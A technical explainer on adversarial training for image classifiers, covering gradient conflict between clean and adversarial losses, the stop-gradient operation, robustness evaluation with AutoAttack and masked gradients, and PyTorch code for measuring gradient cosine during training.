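# Gradient conflict between clean and adversarial losses in adversarial training, and stop-gradient as a remedy

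## Adversarial training and what a stop-gradient does

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice, chosen so that the classifier assigns the wrong label. It generates these images during training and trains the classifier to label them correctly. It is among the most effective defenses, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers have tried to recover some of that accuracy by training one network on both clean and adversarial images, often with a penalty that keeps the network's responses to the two versions of an image close. However, a weight update that improves one of these goals may worsen another, a problem called gradient conflict. One proposed remedy is the stop-gradient, an operation that blocks the training signal along a chosen path through the network.

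### Attacks and the min-max objective

A classifier $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ should assign an image $x$ its correct label $y$. An adversarial example is an image $x' = x + \delta$ that the classifier gets wrong even though the perturbation $\delta$ stays within a budget $\varepsilon$. In most of the experiments discussed here, the budget limits the change to each pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an attacker may shift each one by at most 8 levels. The attacker is usually assumed to be "white-box", meaning they know the architecture and the weights.

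Such an attacker can look for $\delta$ by computing how the classification loss $L$, the penalty for a wrong prediction, changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right)$$

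Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel whose change exceeds the budget back to the budget's edge. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack increases the loss.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the standard form of adversarial training on this attack. Their objective is a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

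$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right)$$

The inner problem is the attack, the search for the worst perturbation of each image. The outer problem is ordinary training on those worst cases. To see whether PGD comes near the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but very similar loss values, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that gradient attacks of this kind can't raise the loss much further.

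New work still starts from this objective. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) states it in the same form and describes a failure that can occur when the inner attack is too weak. A network trained with single-step FGSM can learn to resist only that attack. Its accuracy under PGD can collapse to nearly 0% within a few epochs, while its accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above its accuracy on clean images.

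Even successful adversarial training involves a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) proposed AR-AT, a training method that relies on a stop-gradient. The figures that motivate it, from the conference slides by Waseda and colleagues, are for ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

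| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.17% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 82.45% | 50.04% |

So the network loses almost 12 points of clean accuracy and still misclassifies about half of the attacked images. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and the slides do not name the one behind the 50.04%, so that figure means little by itself. In their paper, Waseda and colleagues report 83.77% clean accuracy for adversarial training with the same network and dataset, and 42.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger standard test.

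Adversarial training may not always have to reduce clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found that on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training shrinks as the labeled training set grows. They also point out that human vision is both accurate and robust to these perturbations, so a classifier with both properties exists. Better training methods could therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

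### Three training objectives

Methods differ mainly in which losses they add together. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The representations $z$ and $z'$ are the lists of numbers that some layer of the network produces for the images $x$ and $x'$.

Standard adversarial training uses the adversarial image alone:

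$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

A weighted sum brings the clean image back in, with a number $a$ between 0 and 1 that sets the balance:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = a\,\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'), y) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y)$$

Another option is to learn the labels from clean images only and to obtain robustness from an invariance loss, a penalty on the distance $D$ between the two representations:

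$$L_{\text{inv}} = \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \gamma\, D(z, z')$$

The weight $\gamma$ controls how strongly training pushes the representations together. Waseda and colleagues begin their analysis with a loss that contains the classification terms and the invariance penalty.

The best-known example of the clean-plus-invariance form is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity: the error rate under attack equals the error rate on clean images plus a "boundary error", the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary. The TRADES loss has one term for each part:

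$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In TRADES, $z$ and $z'$ are the network's final predictions, not the activations of an inner layer. Unlike Mądry's attack, the TRADES attack maximizes the divergence between these predictions and doesn't use the label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x$, so the algorithm adds a tiny amount of random noise to $x$ before starting the attack.

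Raising the weight $1/\lambda$ increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several weights and attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD. At a weight of 0.1, the network reached 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy, compared with 87.01% and 44.68% at 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at 5. At higher weights, each additional point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Going from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by two. Later work commonly uses a weight of 6. Methods that address gradient conflict aim to improve this trade-off, whereas changing the weight only selects a point on it.

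### Gradients on shared weights

In all of these objectives, one set of weights processes both versions of the image. The gradient of a loss, $\nabla_\theta L$, is a list with one number per weight, which says how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short distance against the gradient. Two losses give two gradients, $g_A$ and $g_B$, and each step moves the weights against their sum. The inner product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If it is positive, a small step against either gradient lowers both losses. The gradients conflict if it is negative, because a small step against one gradient then raises the other loss. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through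 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction).

A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. If the gradients of losses A and B are $g_A = (3, 1)$ and $g_B = (-2, 1)$, their inner product is −6 + 1 = −5 and their cosine similarity is about −0.71. The sum of the gradients is $(1, 2)$. A small step against this sum lowers loss A, because $(3,1) \cdot (1,2) = 5$, but leaves loss B unchanged to first order, because $(-2,1) \cdot (1,2) = 0$. A small step against $g_B$ alone would lower loss B.

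### The stop-gradient operation

Deep learning software computes gradients by automatic differentiation. In the forward pass, the program calculates the loss from the inputs and the weights and records every operation. In the backward pass, it applies the chain rule through that record in reverse to get a gradient for each weight. A stop-gradient, often written $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, affects only the backward pass. According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, the operation returns its input unchanged, but automatic differentiation treats the result as a constant. In PyTorch, another library, *torch.Tensor.detach* does the same.

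Three lines of JAX code show the behavior. Each asks for a derivative at $x = 3$, and the comment gives the answer.

```python
jax.grad(lambda x: x * x)(3.0)                                             # 6.0
jax.grad(lambda x: jax.lax.stop_gradient(x) * jax.lax.stop_gradient(x))(3.0)  # 0.0
jax.grad(lambda x: x * jax.lax.stop_gradient(x))(3.0)                      # 3.0
```

All three functions have the value 9. The first has the usual derivative, $2x$. In the second, both factors count as constants, so the derivative is zero. The last is the case that matters for adversarial training. There $x$ appears twice, and the stop-gradient makes one occurrence count as a constant, so only the other contributes to the derivative.

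An invariance loss has the same structure, because the weights affect it through both $z$ and $z'$. For example, if a network has a single weight $\theta = 2$ that multiplies its input, a clean input of 1 and an adversarial input of 1.5 (an unrealistically large perturbation, for easy arithmetic) give $z = 2$ and $z' = 3$. The squared distance between them is 1. The route through $z'$ contributes 3 to the gradient and the route through $z$ contributes −2, for a total of 1. With $\mathrm{sg}(z)$ in place of $z$, the loss is still 1 but the gradient is 3. The invariance loss still updates the weight, but only through the weight's effect on the adversarial representation, while $z$ serves as a fixed target for that step. The choice of side matters, because applying the stop-gradient to $z'$ instead would leave only the route through $z$.

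Almost every implementation of adversarial training also blocks a different gradient, the one that runs back through the attack. The adversarial image $x'$ depends on the weights, since the attack used the network's gradients to build it, so training could differentiate through every step of the attack. These implementations instead treat the finished image as a constant and train on it like any other image. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. By this theorem, for smooth functions, the gradient computed with the worst-case perturbation held fixed gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

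This routine practice cuts the path from the weights to the pixels of $x'$. It leaves the paths from the weights to $z$ and $z'$ intact, because the network must still process both the clean image and the finished adversarial one. Gradients still flow back through both representations to the shared weights, so any conflict between the losses remains.

### Batch normalization

Clean and adversarial images can also affect each other through batch normalization, a type of layer found in ResNet-18 and most similar networks. Training proceeds in batches, often of 128 or 256 images. For each channel of activations, the layer computes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ over the current batch and turns every activation $u$ into

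$$s \cdot \frac{u - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + b$$

where $s$ is a learned scale, $b$ a learned shift and $c$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At test time the layer substitutes running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ that it collected during training. The representation of a training image therefore depends partly on which other images share its batch. If clean and adversarial images go through the same layer, its averages may describe a blend of the two and fit neither well. A stop-gradient does not change this, since the mixing happens in the forward pass.

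### AutoAttack and masked gradients

Measured robust accuracy can overestimate the true value, because a stronger attack may lower it. The risk is greatest when gradients are masked, meaning that gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They designed attacks to get around it, which broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

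Masking can be unintentional. Croce and Hein (2020) give a simple example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions and weaknesses exactly the same, but pushes its confidence in the correct label so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. They also identified PGD's fixed step size as a weakness.

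Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR, the same procedure with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect.
- FAB, another white-box attack, of a different design.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image.

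AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They recommended it as a minimal test for new defenses, not a definitive one. It is still routinely used. For example, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) evaluates with AutoAttack and RobustBench, a public benchmark for robust models.

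One warning sign of masked gradients is a PGD accuracy far above the AutoAttack accuracy. Some gap is normal, because PGD is the weaker test. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares two TRADES models trained on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, using different random seeds but otherwise identical setups. One model scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while the other scored 28.7% and 10.4%, an abnormally large gap. Choosing by PGD accuracy alone would favor the second model, which is about half as robust. Most of its accuracy drop under AutoAttack came from Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Black-box attacks succeeding more often than white-box ones is another well-known sign of masked gradients.

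This finding matters for any method with an invariance loss. Li and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the attack used in training. In their explanation, the attack pushes the two predictions apart while training pulls them together, and the network can settle in a state where gradients no longer show how to separate them. The risk depends heavily on the settings. Seven of ten runs showed the problem at a penalty weight of 3 and a batch size of 256, but none did at a weight of 6. A stop-gradient in the training loss is not part of the finished classifier, so it does not directly hide anything from an attacker, but a model trained with one needs the same scrutiny as any other.

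The other sign of masked gradients is accuracy that barely falls as the budget grows. A larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allowed, so attacks should succeed more often. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can shift every pixel by half its range can turn any image uniform gray, which no classifier could label. Yet *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in vote counting, reports 16% robust accuracy for a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, under an iterative gradient attack with a budget of 255/255. The accuracy should have been zero, and the study attributes the difference to masked gradients.

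*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, applies these checks. It sweeps the budget from 2/255 to 64/255, raises the PGD steps from 1 to 200, and confirms that Square Attack does less damage than the white-box attacks. Passing such checks is reassuring but not conclusive. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the familiar symptoms do not cover every case of masking, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a completely ineffective defense could pass its entire checklist. The latter also recommends adding adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defense.

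## Why clean and adversarial losses disagree about the same weights

The cause of gradient conflict is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where the worst perturbation of any input has an exact formula. Clean training uses every feature that is informative about the label, even weak ones. An attacker can reverse the weak features, so adversarial training reduces the classifier's reliance on them.

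### A linear classifier under attack

Suppose that the label $y$ is −1 or +1 and that the classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds one weight for each input feature. The margin $m = y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive if the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, falls as the margin grows:

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

An attacker wants the smallest possible margin. Changing feature $i$ by $\delta_i$ changes the margin by $y w_i \delta_i$, so the best attack moves every feature by the full budget in the harmful direction, $\delta = -y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. This lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The adversarial loss is therefore

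$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log(1 + e^{-m + \varepsilon\|w\|_1})$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this loss and noted that FGSM, which only approximates the worst attack on a neural network, finds it exactly for logistic regression. Their logistic regression model's error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when the attack could shift each pixel by a quarter of its range.

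Differentiating the two losses gives

$$\nabla_w L_{\text{clean}} = -q\,yx, \qquad \nabla_w L_{\text{adv}} = -q'\,\big(yx - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label on the clean input, and $q'$ is the same probability on the attacked input. Both are positive, so they affect the lengths of the gradients but not their directions. The clean update, a step against the gradient, therefore points along $yx$, and the adversarial update along $yx - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$.

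If a feature supports the correct label with strength $yx_i = 0.1$ and already has a positive weight, the clean update raises that weight. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the adversarial update has the entry $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$ and lowers it. The two updates have opposite signs on every feature weaker than $\varepsilon$ whose weight has the sign that helps on the clean input. If the weight has the wrong sign, both updates push it toward the right one. On features stronger than $\varepsilon$, the adversarial update still raises a positive weight, but by less than the clean update does.

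The term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ resembles $L^1$ weight decay, a penalty that pushes all weights towards zero. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that weight decay never stops pushing, whereas the adversarial term sits inside the loss and its effect fades once the classifier is confident on attacked inputs, because $q'$ is then close to zero. If a classifier is too simple to reach that confidence, the term keeps shrinking its weights, and adversarial training makes its underfitting worse. An invariance loss would act on the same term, since the clean and adversarial scores differ by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$.

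Mixing the two losses reduces the pressure on weak features but doesn't remove it. If $q$ and $q'$ were equal, the update for $L_{\text{mix}}$ would point along $yx - a\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which is the adversarial update for the smaller budget $a\varepsilon$. But the attack lowers the margin, which makes $q'$ larger than $q$, so the effective budget lies between $a\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

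### One strong feature and many weak ones

Opposite signs on some features do not yet make a gradient conflict, which requires a negative inner product over all the weights. As an illustration, take an input with one feature of strength 1.0 and $k$ features of strength 0.1, a budget of 0.3, and weights that are all positive. The clean update points along $(1, 0.1, \dots, 0.1)$ and the adversarial update along $(0.7, -0.2, \dots, -0.2)$. Their inner product is proportional to

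$$1 \times 0.7 + k \times 0.1 \times (-0.2) = 0.7 - 0.02k$$

The cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial gradients is about 0.24 with 20 weak features, zero with 35, and about −0.16 with 50. Each weak feature has little effect, but enough of them together outweigh the strong one.

By the same calculation, if every weight has the helpful sign, the clean and adversarial gradients for any input conflict when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\|x\|_2^2 / \|x\|_1$, the sum of the squared features divided by the sum of their absolute values. This threshold is 0.4 for 20 weak features and 0.25 for 50, so inputs whose evidence is spread over many weak features produce conflict at smaller $\varepsilon$.

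*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a data distribution of this kind. One feature equals the label $y$ 95% of the time. Each of $d$ other features is mostly noise, with variance 1 and a small mean $\eta y$ that has the same sign as the label. If $\eta = 4/\sqrt{d}$, averaging the weak features gives over 99% clean accuracy. But an attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can shift each mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and a classifier that relies on the average is then almost always wrong.

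When all weights are small and positive, the average clean update is proportional to $(0.9, \eta, \dots, \eta)$ and the average adversarial update to $(0.9 - 2\eta, -\eta, \dots, -\eta)$, so for large $d$ they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.90. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a support vector machine, another linear classifier, reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy if it minimizes the clean loss. If it minimizes the adversarial loss, it uses only the strong feature and reaches 95% on both. They saw a similar difference in linear models of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, where the standard model gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels and the robust one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold.

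### A measure of conflict and its bound

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that combines the angle between the clean gradient $g_c$ and the adversarial gradient $g_a$ with their lengths:

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)\big)$$

A small $\mu$ is meant to indicate that both losses have converged and that their gradients point in similar directions, but either condition alone can make $\mu$ small. If both gradients are tiny, $\mu$ is tiny whatever the angle between them. A positive $\mu$ also does not imply a negative inner product. In the example with 20 weak features, $\mu$ is about 0.94 (setting $q$ and $q'$ to 1), although the gradients do not conflict.

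The measure has a simple upper bound. Expanding the squared distance between the gradients gives

$$\|g_a - g_c\|^2 = \|g_a\|^2 + \|g_c\|^2 - 2\,g_a \cdot g_c = \big(\|g_a\| - \|g_c\|\big)^2 + 2\mu$$

and since the squared term on the right cannot be negative,

$$\mu \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|g_a - g_c\|^2$$

The two gradients use the same loss and weights and differ only in the input, which is $x$ for the clean gradient and $x + \delta$ for the adversarial one. Suppose that moving the input a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $Kr$ for some constant $K$. Then $\mu$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}K^2\|\delta\|_2^2$. If the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, this is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}K^2\varepsilon^2$. If it limits the change to each of $d$ pixel values separately, $\|\delta\|_2^2$ is at most $d\,\varepsilon^2$, and the bound becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}K^2 d\,\varepsilon^2$.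 Both bounds grow with the square of the budget.

Xue and colleagues reach the same conclusion through a first-order approximation of the loss. For the per-pixel budget, they give a bound of order $d^2\varepsilon^2$, which is correct but looser than necessary by a factor of $d$ (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image).

An upper bound on $\mu$ cannot support their inference that conflict becomes more serious as the budget grows, because it limits how large $\mu$ can be without showing that $\mu$ rises. For example, when the linear classifier has only its strong feature, the updates are 1 and $1 - \varepsilon$, which point the same way for every budget below 1. So $\mu$ stays at zero while the bound, $\varepsilon^2/2$, grows.

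Their better evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained logistic regression to distinguish the MNIST digits one and two, at 32 × 32 pixels, for 20 epochs on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss. They used the exact formula for the worst perturbation, so a weak attack or masked gradients could not have distorted the results. Across six perturbation budgets from 0.05 to 0.3, $\mu$ grew almost quadratically with the budget. In a two-dimensional plot of the gradients for individual images, the clean and adversarial gradients formed increasingly separate groups.

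In this experiment, $\mu$ rose with the budget, as the linear derivation would suggest for images with many faint cues. Clean and robust accuracy both fell, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign that conflict harms both. But the experiment varied only the budget, and a larger budget makes the attack stronger and the robust task harder. That would lower accuracy even if the gradients did not interfere.

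### Inefficient updates and best compromises

When clean and adversarial gradients conflict, an update may be inefficient, meaning some other step would improve both losses more. It may also be that no single set of weights is best at both tasks. A better way of combining gradients can fix an inefficient update, but it can't produce weights that are best at both tasks if none exist.

In the two-weight network described earlier, with gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, the summed update was inefficient because it left loss B unchanged, while a step against $(0, 1)$ would have lowered both losses. Such a step always exists unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. In the example with 50 weak features, raising only the strong feature's weight lowers both losses.

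Negative inner products can also be harmless. With 50 weak features, following the plain sum of the two gradients still lowers both losses as long as $q'$ is less than five times $q$. Once the weights have grown, $q'/q$ can exceed five, and the clean loss then starts to rise. How much a conflict matters depends on the relative lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them.

The situation is different at a best compromise, or Pareto optimum, where no change to the weights can lower one loss without raising the other. By definition, no step improves both losses there, so the gradients must be exactly opposed, unless one of them is zero. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) gives the formal condition, called Pareto stationarity. For two losses, there must be a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 such that

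$$\lambda\, g_c + (1 - \lambda)\, g_a = 0$$

*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) gives a minimal example with one weight and the losses $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, which have minima at 0 and 1. Gradient descent on their sum from $\theta = 2$ starts with gradients of 2 and 1, which have the same sign. The gradients begin to oppose each other when $\theta$ drops below 1, and they cancel at $\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where they are $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the run ends. The optimizer is working correctly, since anywhere between 0 and 1 a step that lowers one loss raises the other, and minimizing the sum selects the midpoint.

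At any minimum of $L_{\text{mix}}$, the weighted clean and adversarial gradients add up to zero, so their cosine over the whole training set is −1 unless both vanish. Strong conflict late in training therefore does not prove that the optimizer is at fault.

Pareto stationarity, where the gradients cancel, does not prove that training has succeeded. According to *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), every Pareto optimum is Pareto stationary, but the converse requires convex losses, which have no poor local minima. Even with convex losses, stationarity guarantees only that no other weights improve every loss at once. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so their gradients can also cancel when some distant set of weights would do better on both tasks.

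Xue and colleagues believe that this happens in practice. In the 2025 version of their paper, they say gradient conflict is the main reason weighted averages of the two losses miss the best trade-offs, because it leaves the weights stuck in undesirable local optima. Their two-digit experiment can't support that explanation, because both losses of a linear classifier are convex and so have no poor local minima. Evidence for it has to come from neural networks, and specifically from whether a different update rule, such as the one they propose, finds weights that are better on both measures.

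In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show what moving between compromises looks like in a real network. They trained a Wide ResNet, a broader relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a weighted combination of three gradients. These came from clean images, adversarial images, and adversarial images after a small worst-case change to the network's weights. They fixed the clean gradient's coefficient and let an algorithm choose the other two for each batch.

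| Coefficient of the clean gradient | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |

Subtracting some of the clean gradient raised PGD accuracy further, but always lowered clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues describe this as a shift in the balance between the two, not as evidence that fitting clean images is harmful in general. The gain may also be partly specific to PGD. When their algorithm chose all three coefficients, it scored about 2.5 points higher under PGD than a baseline that used only the weight-perturbed gradient, but 0.4 points lower under AutoAttack.

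Their measurements also suggest that the underlying gradients agreed more than they conflicted. In that version, the clean coefficient was usually negative, yet the full update had a positive component along the clean gradient in over 99% of late-training batches. That component must have come from the two adversarial gradients, which together pointed partly in the same direction as the clean one.

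### Whether one model can be best at both

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a data distribution and proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1 - \beta$ on it has robust accuracy of at most $19\beta$. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is thus at most 19% accurate under attack. More data or a larger network would not help, because a classifier can reach high clean accuracy only by using features that the attacker controls.

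The loss of accuracy may also come from the model. Nakkiran attributed it to classifiers that are too simple, such as linear ones, according to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026). Morris and colleagues prove a complementary result for two-class problems with completely flexible classifiers. As the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the decision boundary of the most robust classifier approaches that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners.

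This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, in which the budget is as large as the gap between the class means on every weak feature. The constants in the new bound depend on the data, so the bound is informative only when the budget is small compared with the distances between the classes. The version for finite datasets also requires a sample size that grows exponentially with the input dimension, and for CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget, that number would have thousands of digits.

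*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training of linear transformers, a restricted class of models, leaves clean error above the optimum by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

Neither these theorems nor the example of human vision determines which case applies to photographs. People score lower than machine learning models on some benchmarks, and Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models may get their advantage from brittle features that people ignore. If so, a classifier as robust as a person might have to give up some of the accuracy that standard training achieves.

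### Limited training data

Raghunathan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't assume an impossible task or a restricted model. They analyze linear regression, in which the model predicts a number $\theta \cdot x$ and the true weights $\theta^*$ make no errors on clean or perturbed inputs. There are more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. They study the one with the smallest Euclidean length, which gradient descent finds if it starts from zero.

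In their three-feature example, with numbers chosen here for illustration, the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the only training input is $(0, 0, 1)$, with target 1. The shortest weights that fit it are $(0, 0, 1)$. If we add a perturbed version of the input, $(1, 1, 0)$, whose true target is also 1, the shortest weights that fit both are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong. If the features are uncorrelated in the test data, with a mean square of 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the expected squared error on clean inputs rises from 1 to 2.75.

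Clean test error nearly triples here without any gradient conflict. The gradient of each example's loss is a multiple of its input, and the two inputs are perpendicular, so the inner product of the gradients is zero at every step of training. Both training losses reach zero. Test error rises because the extra data, although correctly labeled, leads to a worse estimate of the weights in directions that the data does not determine. Once the training inputs cover every direction, both fits recover the true weights and the extra data no longer raises test error.

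If the same thing happens in neural networks, removing gradient conflict would not recover all of the lost clean accuracy. It would also be hard to tell why a remedy works. A stop-gradient changes which of many well-fitting solutions training reaches, so it could improve test accuracy for reasons unrelated to conflict.

Under the limited-data account, more information about ordinary images should help, even if the gradients are combined as before. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this with robust self-training, in which a standard classifier labels a large set of unlabeled images and a second network then trains robustly on those images and the original ones. They proved that, in linear regression, this procedure never gives higher clean error than standard training. On CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabeled images and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient attack.

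| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Self-training improved both measures by a wide margin, which suggests that a shortage of data accounts for much of the trade-off at this scale. The shortage does not explain all of it, since standard training with the same unlabeled images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, 4.6 points higher than the adversarially trained network. Raghunathan and colleagues leave open whether enough unlabeled data would close the gap.

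Evidence is mixed on whether more labeled data narrows the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training. The gap shrank on CIFAR-10, as mentioned earlier, but Tsipras and colleagues saw one emerge as the training set grew. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but with more it fell behind standard training. Both trends could fit a pattern found in theoretical work by Min, Chen and Karbasi, which Raghunathan and colleagues mention. In that work, the gap for weak attackers first widens and then closes as data accumulates, but it never closes for strong attackers, whose perturbations can change the true label.

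## Measuring gradient conflict during training

Researchers measure gradient conflict by computing the gradients of two losses during training and comparing them, because a drop in clean accuracy doesn't prove that the gradients conflict. The result depends on which losses they choose and how they average. Some published figures that look like widespread conflict may only show that the two gradients are unrelated.

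### The procedure

1. Choose two losses, such as the clean and the adversarial classification loss.
2. Take a batch of images, attack it, and keep the resulting adversarial images fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of each loss at the current weights, before any update.
4. Calculate the inner product and the cosine over all shared weights, and then separately for each layer.
5. Repeat this throughout training and with several batch sizes.

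Both gradients must come from the same batch and the same weights. Otherwise, a difference between them could simply reflect different images or an update in between. Xue and colleagues build this comparison into their training algorithm, which computes both gradients and their cosine for every batch. In PyTorch it takes a few lines:

```python
weights = list(model.parameters())
g_a = torch.autograd.grad(loss_a, weights, retain_graph=True, materialize_grads=True)
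g_b = torch.autograd.grad(loss_b, weights, materialize_grads=True)

def cosine(u, v):
    return torch.cosine_similarity(u.flatten(), v.flatten(), dim=0)

by_tensor = [cosine(u, v) for u, v in zip(g_a, g_b)]
overall = cosine(torch.cat([u.flatten() for u in g_a]),
                 torch.cat([v.flatten() for v in g_b]))
```

This code returns the gradients without passing them to the optimizer, so it doesn't change the update. Reusing the losses the training step has already computed is safest, because an extra forward pass in training mode would shift the running averages in batch normalization. If a loss does not depend on some weights, as with the final layer's weights and an invariance loss on the second-to-last layer, the code sets their gradient to zero. Such weights should stay out of the comparison, because they pull the cosine toward zero.

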